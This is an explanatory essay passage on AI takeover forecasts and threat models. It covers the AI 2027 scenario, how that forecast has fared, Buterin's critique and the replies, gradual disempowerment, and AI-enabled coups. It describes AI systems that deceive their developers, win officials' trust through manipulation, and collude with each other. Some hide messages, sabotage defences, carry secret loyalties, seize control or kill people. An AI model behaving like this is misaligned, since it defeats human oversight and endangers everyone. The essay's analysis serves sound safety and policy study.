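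Calculation alone can sometimes show that a machine is possible. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who worked out in 1903 that rockets could reach space. His equation gives a rocket's final speed as its exhaust speed multiplied by ln(m₀/m₁), where m₀ is its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust can reach about 4.5 kilometres per second, the fuelled rocket must have about 12 times its empty mass. With gunpowder, even at a generous 1 kilometre per second, it would need about 73,000 times its empty mass. Tsiolkovsky had found which fuel would work, but no rocket reached space for another 41 years, and engineers spent much of that time on problems his equation did not cover.

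Epoch AI admits to choosing favourable examples, but wants more people to do this kind of work with explicit assumptions about AI. A researcher would choose one technology, such as molecular manufacturing, assume a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts, and estimate how long they would need to build it. If they could build it within a few years, a superintelligence presumably could too, even if nobody can predict how. If they could not, supporters of the argument would have to say what extra ability would let a superintelligence succeed. Such studies would give critics something specific to test. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, a study of how quickly robots could expand solar power.

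For now, the evidence from 2026 makes some unknown means of winning much more credible than others. An AI system can look for flaws in software and codes, and test attacks on them, entirely on a computer. But finding a flaw is not the same as using it, and METR notes that records of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited are growing much more slowly than records of known ones. Self-copying machines and new pathogens would also need laboratories, materials and time, which an AI system would have to get from people or from robots that people had built. It would therefore face many of the practical problems in Karnofsky's scenario, even if it were much cleverer than the systems he imagined.

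## The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit, dates every step from the first clumsy AI agents to, in one of its two endings, the death of nearly everyone in 2030. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, deliberately left open how a superintelligence would win. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

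In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said he wrote a first version in early 2024. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 people. The first ending they finished described a disaster, so they added a more hopeful one that branches off in October 2027. The title refers to the year they considered most likely for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

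### From measured trends to assumed inventions

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, and DeepCent, its main Chinese competitor.

| Period | Events in the scenario | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 to end of 2026 | AI agents become useful programmers and speed up OpenBrain's own research. China merges its AI projects. | Trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores |
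| January to March 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's best model. OpenBrain builds Agent-3, a superhuman programmer. | Trend in the length of coding tasks, plus two new training and reasoning methods |
| April to September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher and works against its developer. | Estimates of how much AI can speed up research, and guesses about its aims |
| October 2027 | An employee leaks a warning, and a committee decides whether to go on. | Judgment, informed by the exercises |
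| November 2027 to 2030 | Superintelligence, new weapons and a robot economy | Analogies and judgment |

"AI 2027" says its forecast mostly extends straight lines on graphs through the end of 2026. After that, the scenario has AI speeding up its own development, which it calls inherently much less predictable.

AI 2027 forecasts beyond existing technology by extrapolating one trend, the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. The testing organisation METR measures this length by how long a skilled person would need for the task. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doublings keep getting shorter, then by March 2027 AI systems could succeed at tasks that take people years.

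The forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling takes less time than the one before. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, requires 11 doublings. At a steady four months each, they take 44 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, they take only 27, and the task length becomes infinite after 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … adds up to 40. Lifland told Filan that he set the rate of shortening largely by intuition. He argues that the curve must eventually bend upwards because an AI better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, which is plausible, but we can't infer from this when the curve will bend.

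Agent-3 also needs two inventions. In 2025, language models could carry out long chains of reasoning only by writing them in words, which people could read. Each token, or piece of a word, carries about 16.6 bits of information if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (log₂ 100,000). With the first invention, "neuralese", the model feeds thousands of internal numbers straight back into itself. These could carry over 1,000 times as much information as a token, but people could not easily read them. In the second, iterated distillation and amplification, developers give a model much more computing time so that it produces better answers, train a new model to produce those answers quickly, and repeat the process.

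Neither idea was new. Researchers at Meta published a version of neuralese in 2024, and the Go program AlphaGo had learned by a form of the second method. Both therefore count as foreseeable inventions by MacIntyre's test, and AI 2027 only had to guess when they would become worth their cost.

By June 2027 OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI. But only about half of earlier AI progress came from algorithms, and the other half came from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. Overall progress is therefore about 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). In September Agent-4 raises the speed of algorithmic research to 50 times normal. Its training has rewarded success and the appearance of honesty, and it ends up with aims its developers did not intend. Their tests raise suspicions but are inconclusive. A committee of company and government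 officials must decide whether to keep using it while DeepCent is two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust with excellent advice. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons and promises better ones, while the Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing. Both countries set up special zones where robots build factories that make more robots. The two AIs secretly cooperate against humanity and design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer kind of AI. The switch works, although nobody has time to be sure, and control of the AI may rest with very few people.

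The evidence for the robot economy is thin. AI 2027 cites the conversion of industry in the Second World War, car factories that produce their own weight in cars in less than a year, and insects that double their numbers in weeks. It suggests that a robot economy could at first double in about a year, compared with roughly twenty years for the human economy. The car comparison is weak because a car factory does not make the machine tools, chips and steel needed for another car factory. The scenario gives little detail about the weapons beyond broad types, such as drones and hypersonic missiles.

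### How the forecast has done so far

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on measurable predictions at about 65 percent of the forecast pace and judged most of the other predictions on track. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the figure to between 70 and 90 percent.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
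| 85 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent, and 81 percent by the end of the year |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Much larger training runs by late 2025 | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's, though companies reveal little |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0 to 2 months |
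| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| Best Chinese models six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months on one index, which may understate the gap |
| Leading company secure against top criminal hackers and insiders by mid-2026 | Probably not |

In the scenario, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and ends after 32 months. At the February figure of 65 percent of that pace, it would begin after 32 months, at the end of 2027, and end after 49 months, in the spring of 2029. The AI Futures Project moved the jump to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

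Part of the improvement between February and August may come from a change in method, because the August grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which was among the worst misses. A single figure for pace also doesn't distinguish events that happen late from events that never happen. China may merge its AI projects later than forecast or never do it, and if it never does, the scenario would be wrong about more than timing. Nor do the grades count developments that the scenario left out. Its entries for 2026 don't mention AI solving dozens of famous open problems in mathematics, which was among that year's most striking results.

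*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, was more favorable, putting real events only about a month behind the scenario. But it judged predictions made only a few months ahead, and the best SWE-bench score at the end of 2025 was still below the forecast for mid-2025. The revenue forecast has remained close. The scenario's leading company reaches annual revenue of $55 billion in 2026, and Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI was at about $50 billion.

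At 70 to 90 percent of the forecast pace, the 20 months from April 2025 to December 2026 cover 14 to 18 months of the story, so the world would now be somewhere between the scenario's June and October 2026. The grades so far therefore cover only the part that extended measured trends. The predictions about Agent-4, the committee and the robots remain untested.

Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier since the scenario came out. His median date for AGI was 2028 at publication and then slipped to about 2030. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for automated coding became earlier, moving from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Lifland expects AGI several years later than Kokotajlo does.

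The August update includes a simple model for forecasting automated coding, in which u is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers and u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that u is now 2, that u − 1 doubles every five months, and that automated coding arrives when u reaches 20. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. If u is now 1.04, the lowest figure from a METR study that METR thinks is biased downward, it takes nearly nine doublings and the date moves to 2030. Anthropic's staff put u at about 4. Starting from 1.04 instead of 4 delays the forecast by more than two years.

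### The 2021 forecast and the benchmark contests

Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, covering the next five years. *AI 2027* lists the earlier scenario's main successful predictions: models that reason step by step in text, using more computing power when a model answers, sweeping controls on AI chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that, without the date, the 2021 scenario could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

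Kokotajlo's main political prediction was that AI propaganda and censorship would become so effective that the internet would split into separate ideological territories, but nothing on that scale has happened. He also expected AI to match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero had already reached the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. Nobody has calculated what share of his predictions were correct.

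Other forecasters answered narrower questions about the same years. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then about 7 percent. The forecasters expected 13 percent by June 2022, but Google's Minerva scored 50. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57 percent and the result was about 68. They came closer on the other two benchmarks, predicting 73 percent for recognising actions in video (the result was 75) and 70 percent for classifying images that someone had tampered with (the result was 67).

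Minerva combined a large model, a great deal of mathematical text and written-out reasoning. Kokotajlo had anticipated the reasoning method in his story about how people would use language models. When the contest opened, researchers had not yet shown how much the method helped, so the jump was hard to predict from past scores.

By 2025 forecasters were instead overestimating progress on coding. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of forecasts for that year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, which was seven points too high. The same respondents expected AI companies' combined revenue to be about half what it was. Readers therefore can't correct for forecasters' errors by assuming they are always too cautious or always too bold.

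Other published records are similarly mixed. State of AI (2026) graded ten of its own predictions from the year before as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) examined eight predictions from a 2024 essay that also expected AGI by 2027. It found three on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided. The wrong prediction was that open-source AI models would fade, which is relevant to whether a single company could pull far ahead of the others.

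### Buterin's case for the defenders

Most critics of *AI 2027* disputed its dates. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, instead objected to how the race ending plays out. In his reading, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet even in this ending, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

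Buterin began with the biological attack, in which Consensus-1 releases a dozen diseases that spread without symptoms, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. He proposed three defences that would reduce the number of people each patient infects. Cleaner indoor air might reduce it fourfold, fast tests followed by quarantine threefold, and a general boost to immunity by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this reduction would stop even measles from spreading.

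The calculation barely works, because Buterin estimated a 10- to 20-fold reduction in transmission, and at the low end measles would still spread. It also assumes that tests detect the disease. If they miss it, people don't quarantine, the reduction is only sixfold, and each patient with a disease as infectious as measles still infects two or three others. To address this, Buterin proposed constantly monitoring the environment for unfamiliar genetic sequences, which he thought would catch even several agents designed to become dangerous only in combination. He conceded that an AI-led biological war would still be extremely dangerous. But an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

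According to Buterin, these defences would work only if Consensus-1 did not already control every local police force and army, it could not hack all the defences at once, and people still wanted to defend themselves.

He thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage in hacking. A superhuman tool for finding bugs is dangerous if only attackers have it, but if everyone has it, developers can run it before they release their software, leaving attackers little to exploit. He expects bugs to survive in unimportant programs, and where people struggle to say what a program should do, but not in the systems that keep us alive. His evidence was weak because it came from an AI-generated survey of how bug rates have fallen over time. HAWK supports his view better, because its weakness was discovered before anyone relied on it.

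Buterin wants people to resist persuasion with the help of AI systems that run on their own devices, are loyal to them, and warn them of manipulation. A person would then face the super-persuader with help from an AI only slightly weaker than it. In a crisis, it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions. But Agent-5 gains influence mainly through ordinary lobbying and very good advice, so an assistant that looked for lies and tricks might find nothing wrong.

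Buterin still favours slowing AI development, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He thinks his argument strengthens the case against racing China and against opposing open AI models, since both can leave one AI far ahead of anything that could resist it.

### The replies

Kokotajlo agreed with much of this in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He granted that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could defeat any particular weapon and that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the story. He also shared Buterin's worry about building one dominant AI.

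His main reply was that the scenario contains no trustworthy rival AI. By 2028 all the most capable AIs are misaligned, and people depend on them to develop the defences. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the AIs could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a poor one. Buterin's loyal assistants would have the same problem, because in the race ending nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal. Demski doubted that having more companies would help if they all trained their models with similar methods on similar data.

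Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might take off, asked whether the AIs could hold back without being caught, since a company could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences and check whether its AI had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo answered that outsiders already disagree with OpenAI's priorities but cannot tell whether the company is dangerous or merely has different views, and that OpenBrain's staff would be in the same position. Lukas Finnveden countered that OpenAI would respond to combined pressure from the government and most of civil society. Kokotajlo accepted that a company whose entire staff distrusted its AI would be a different case.

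Kokotajlo thought that even a six-month lead would probably be too much for defenders to overcome, while Davidson considered six months unimportant when physical infrastructure takes years to build. Who is right depends on whether the attacker needs factories or can win through software and political influence. Even with a government that wanted it built, Britain took about five years to turn the Daventry radar trial into a working network. Yudkowsky doubted that people would prepare in advance at all. He asked why nobody had anticipated the delusions that chatbots can encourage and built an AI to talk people out of them.

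Much of the dispute is about how many AI developers are near the front and whether any of them has a trustworthy system. Evidence on the first question has moved towards Buterin's view, since the AI Futures Project found that America's leading companies were within about two months of each other. A follow-up scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. But close competition helps only if at least one of the AIs is safe. Finnveden expected several misaligned AIs to side with each other against humanity, as in Karnofsky's argument.

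The third disagreement is over whether people would notice if an AI withheld or sabotaged a defence. Nobody has tested this with AI as capable as Agent-5. Some of Buterin's proposals avoid the problem because they don't need a superintelligence to invent anything. For example, people can install air filters and germ-killing lamps now. Both sides agree that slower AI progress would leave more time to put such defences in place.

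### The case for and against writing scenarios

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, up to about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the protective assistants, because nobody could build them until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining whoever tried.

AI 2027's best argument for detailed scenarios is that writing one exposes steps that a general argument can skip. The team tried to write a hopeful ending in which people had more than a few months to make AI safe, but could not find political events that seemed realistic. Lifland regards this as a useful result. It is at least a warning, though a failure to imagine a treaty is weak evidence that no treaty is possible. In July 2026 the same group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios.

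A scenario is also easy to score. Forecasters can see where events diverge from their scenario and adjust their later forecasts, as Kokotajlo now does. In 2026, no one could have used an abstract warning about superintelligence to judge whether events were ahead of or behind schedule.

The main objection is that readers take the details for predictions, and the conjunction fallacy makes this worse. Lifland told Filan that he gave the particular aims assigned to the AIs only about a 10 or 20 percent chance. He also thinks a misaligned AI would probably not kill everyone, since keeping people alive would take few of its resources, although other members of the team put the chance close to 50 percent. Many readers focused on the year in the title, and in November 2025 the team added a note that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive.

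A scenario that chooses the most likely event at every step can still be unlikely as a whole. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each month of some extraordinary event. It probably won't happen in any given month, so a cautious writer always leaves it out. But the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 percent, so the cautious story is probably wrong. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may have contained too few such events, but he knows that critics would have singled out each one as absurd.

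Several scenarios with different assumptions would help readers see which details matter. AI 2027 offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed that few good ones appeared.

### If the technologies were different

The biological weapon is the easiest part of the scenario to replace, because an AI that controlled the armies and factories would have other ways to remove people from power. Lifland considers the outcome "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs run everything and people defer to them. These arguments support the conclusion that humans would lose control more strongly than the conclusion that they would die.

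Neuralese is harder to replace. "AI 2027" suggests substitutes, such as an artificial language that people can't read, or AIs that learn to hide messages in ordinary English. But it says that if the AIs that automate research still think in mostly honest English, developers would find misalignment much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". A different training method could replace iterated distillation and amplification if it were about as fast. Lifland's median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence is now two years, but he gives roughly a one-in-five chance that it takes ten or more, which would give Buterin's defenders time to build their defenses.

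Without a rapid robot economy, the AIs would need human workers for longer, but officials who trusted Agent-5 might not use the extra time. The theft of OpenBrain's model matters because it keeps China close behind, and by one measure China was already close in 2026.

Two arguments depend very little on these inventions. One is that a misaligned AI has more to gain by staying with its developer than by escaping. The big companies own most of the computing power, an escaped AI might get caught, and a trusted one can expect its developer to give it increasing responsibility. The other is that the committee has strong reasons to continue when a competitor is two months behind and the evidence of danger is ambiguous, whatever weapons or robots come later. A reliable test for hidden aims could change the vote, because the members who wanted to continue argued that the evidence against Agent-4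 was inconclusive.

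## AI threat models in which institutions fail

In two other threat models from early 2025, the decisive factor is a change in institutions. Governments, armies and companies have always needed many people to cooperate, and AI could end that need. In one model, people gradually lose their influence without anyone planning it, and in the other, a few people use AI to seize power on purpose. Neither model requires the hostile AI or the biological weapon of *AI 2027*.

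### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that they run on human labour and thought, so a system that harms people too badly eventually fails. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The paper claims only that even the cruellest regimes needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, not that these systems serve people well.

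Disempowerment here means that people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Companies and governments could bring this about just by continuing to replace people wherever a machine does the job better or more cheaply, without any AI system planning it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Shoppers can buy coffee because growers, shippers and baristas work for wages, and because the shoppers have wages to spend. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex work. If AI can do nearly all mental work, there may be no such work left for people to move to. A company that insists on human decisions would then lose business to one that doesn't. People would also have less reason to train for jobs that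 AI may soon do, so employers would need the AI sooner.

People could lose influence while growing richer. Suppose human incomes grow by 3 percent a year for twenty years while the economy grows by 20 percent a year. People end up about 80 percent richer, but if they began with all the income, they end up with less than 5 percent of it, because (1.03/1.20)²⁰ ≈ 0.047. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford necessities.

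Their account of culture treats ideas and habits as competing to spread. Until now ideas have needed human hosts, so an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and read content, so an idea could spread because it suits machines. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. But people spread Sydney because they found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that ideas can spread without human hosts.

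States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. The need for skilled workers and willing recruits gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies, policed its citizens with drones and surveillance software, and had AI draft its laws would need far less from its people. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

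*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, takes the comparison further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state spends heavily on its citizens but gives them little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So the comparison is better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would become destitute, and they may not lose influence where strong institutions came first.

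### How the three systems weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between voters, the state and companies can spread harmful influence as easily as helpful influence, so voters might fail to restrain the state, and the state might fail to restrain companies. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both the law and public attitudes. AI companies that earned most of a country's income could likewise lobby for rules that let them replace more people, and pay for content that made this seem normal.

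Trying to repair one system can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they rely on the payments and the government no longer depends on them. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that many citizens might become something like full-time activists, because the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to pay their group more. A country could avoid this by refusing to automate, but it would risk falling behind countries that automated.

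### Coups that need few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025) concerns people who would exploit the same change deliberately. Rose Hadshar wrote it with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, who both took part in the debate over Buterin's essay. Even a dictator cannot seize a country alone. The AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) starts with how people stage coups without AI. In August 1991 the hardliners who detained Gorbachev included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but officers were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly join the side they expect to win, which is why plotters hurry to capture the broadcasting station.

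Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

1. A head of state or a military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
2. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems they supply to others. Military robots might pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
3. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves, and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

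Plotters could seize power without outgunning a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

The safeguards proposed against these dangers would have AI companies make rules against using their systems to seize power, enforce those rules even against their own leaders, check each system for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several outside parties. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the companies more closely, and buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers.

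A plot that relies on AI systems tends to be more likely to succeed when they come from fewer suppliers. Suppose a plot succeeds only if 20 commanders all obey, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If copies of one AI system replace the commanders, they will probably all decide the same way, and the chance rises to about 90 percent. With five independent systems, it is 59 percent (0.9⁵). Real officers watch one another, so 12 percent is too low, and 59 percent is probably too low because AI companies use similar methods and data.

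The safeguards are weakest against a head of state, who may have the power to change the rules. A president who wanted AI systems loyal to them personally could dismiss the officials who insisted on using several suppliers, though the dismissals would at least be a public warning.

### What depends on today's AI industry

Both threat models appeared when the most capable AI systems were very large models built by a handful of companies. The table shows what would happen to each premise if many firms could build equally capable systems cheaply.

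| Premise | Threat model | With many cheap, capable AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions treat people better when they need them | *Gradual Disempowerment* | No change |
| Seizing power takes many people's cooperation | *AI-Enabled Coups* | No change |
| AI can do nearly all the work that institutions need people for | Both | No change |
| Competition punishes those who keep people in charge | *Gradual Disempowerment* | Stronger |
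| A few people control the most capable systems | *AI-Enabled Coups* | No longer true |
| Many agencies rely on the same supplier | *AI-Enabled Coups* | Weaker |

The premises about what institutions and coups require describe politics before AI, so no change in AI design could make them false. The premise about work depends on what AI can do, not how it does it, although replacing soldiers and farm workers would also require capable robots. A head of state could automate an army with systems from any supplier, so that route to a coup does not depend on today's AI industry.

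Spreading AI across more companies and countries protects against coups but could make gradual disempowerment harder to halt. When Davidson tried to construct the best case for gradual disempowerment, he imagined about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of firms adapting their models, and several rival blocs of countries, because a smaller group could more easily agree to stop. Spreading AI still seems worth the risk, since a coup could be over in days while a slow loss of influence leaves some time to respond.

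### Revolutions without soldiers to win over

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an AI-run security service could predict unrest and suppress it early, leaving people without revolution as a last resort. Kuran's threshold model suggests that a government might have to replace surprisingly little of the population, though Kulveit and colleagues do not calculate how much.

In the first of Kuran's imaginary societies, one woman's unpleasant experience at a ministry set off a cascade that left nine of the ten people in opposition. If the government had already replaced persons 4, 5 and 6 with machines that never change sides, persons 1, 2 and 3 would still have joined, but the uprising would have stopped at 30 percent because person 7 joins only once opposition reaches 60 percent. If the government had instead replaced persons 8, 9 and 10, its most reliable supporters, opposition would have reached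 70 percent. A ruler therefore gains most by replacing waverers, such as conscripts and junior officials. However, the model leaves out firepower, and a government whose machines held all the weapons might survive even 70 percent opposition.

AI could also tell rulers what their citizens privately think, which communist governments knew only imperfectly. Rulers could then arrest a discontented citizen or settle her complaint before she joined with others. Either response would make a revolution less likely. Settling the complaint would also improve her life, at least while the ruler still had a reason to care about unrest.

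Automating armed forces may make a different kind of sudden collapse more likely. Soldiers usually change sides unit by unit, which gives the government some warning, but copies of one AI system could all change sides after a single software update, stolen password or hidden instruction. A regime that was safe from its own people could fall overnight to an engineer, a foreign intelligence service or the AI itself. Its citizens might gain nothing, because the new ruler would not need them either. This is inferred from a simple model, and no government has yet automated enough of its forces to test it.

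Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, draws on Kuran to argue that gradual scenarios wrongly assume a passive society. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, and the American screenwriters who won limits on AI after striking in 2023. He argues that a long, gradual loss of power could end in a revolt that seemed to come without warning. Fear of superintelligence might also change the course of AI before anyone builds it, which he calls a social singularity. He doubts that people would lose influence worldwide, since Europe, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers in different ways.

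These examples show that people resist new technology, but not that their resistance succeeds. Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the British army helped suppress the Luddites. Under the threshold model, his argument applies only for a limited time, because strikers and rebels have the most leverage while the state still needs them or people like them.

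### Owners, voters and kings

The most detailed criticism of gradual disempowerment is Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that some would still own the companies and the chips. AI advisers could invest the income for them, and governments could tax it. The result would be extreme inequality, but a few people would still be in charge.

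Davidson also finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies could end up powerless. If developers had made AI reliably honest, it would warn these leaders of what was coming, and only a few dozen people would have to agree to prevent it. He guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

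Kulveit replied that formal control often outlasts real control. British officials have collected customs duties in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in the duties and could spend the money, but today's king has almost no such power. Owners would also depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Another reply observed that wages are a kind of insurance, because workers who lose their savings can earn more. Without jobs, nearly everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if they lose their pension.

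A commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I after a civil war, and French revolutionaries guillotined Louis XVI. If AI systems took power this way, the threat model would be much closer to an ordinary AI takeover. The kings' power also passed to other people, which fits Davidson's prediction of concentrated power better than Kulveit's prediction of general powerlessness.

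One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested a peaceful route to AI takeover. A leader might accept a century of wealth and power, knowing that an AI would then take control and do as it pleased. Rivals would feel pressure to accept the same bargain to stay competitive. This is possible, but it assumes that leaders who could have loyal AI successors would settle for ones that aren't loyal.

Davidson's objection narrows the conclusion from the disempowerment of all humanity to that of nearly all. He finds it much more convincing that market competition and cultural change would disempower most people while a small elite kept control, even without a coup. The difference would be small for someone outside that elite.

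### What past automation shows

New technology has usually made people better off, and industrial states came to serve their citizens more than earlier states had. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this happened because growing economies still needed people. According to 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud argues that democracy came from competition between nations rather than from moral enlightenment. 80,000 Hours likewise says the Industrial Revolution made educated citizens valuable to the state, in its summary of an earlier interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*.

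A state's need for people's labour cannot fully explain why it looks after them. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote and partly because younger voters expect to grow old. Laws and customs can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. It is less clear whether they could protect almost an entire population in that position, because today's pensioners have working relatives and fellow voters whom the state still needs.

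### Whether anyone could test it

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a structural argument, which one reader called "indefinite pessimism" because it gives a reason to expect harm without saying what form the harm will take. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many social systems have no outside standard for measuring how well they serve people. They propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of large corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Such measures could provide evidence against the theory. If AI took over most paid work in several countries and their governments remained as responsive to voters as before, the theory's central premise would look wrong.

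Davidson thinks people can wait for the problems to appear, since a slow process gives them time to understand it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process would damage the institutions people rely on to correct mistakes. Early signs could also mislead people. In a simplified model they present, wages rise for years as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. The claim that people would lose their influence permanently is even harder to test. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment, and disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

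The evidence from 2026 shows more delegation to AI than displacement of people. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), a review of data on AI adoption, investment and robots, finds that AI is changing how people and machines divide work without eliminating human labour. People still set goals, take responsibility and have the power to override the machine. Fortune, citing Census Bureau figures, reported in December that a quarter of US businesses use AI, and HRD America put US unemployment in November at 4.0 percent. There is no sign in either figure that employers have stopped needing people. But officials who can override an AI system may seldom do so, and employment statistics would not show this.

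*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for the loss of influence in individual conversations with an AI assistant, checking whether the assistant risks distorting users' beliefs, replacing their value judgments or leading them to act against their own values. It finds severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The study connects this to gradual disempowerment through teams of people and AI. If these teams outcompete people working alone but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing part of it.

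## Safety thresholds and plans for dangers nobody has listed

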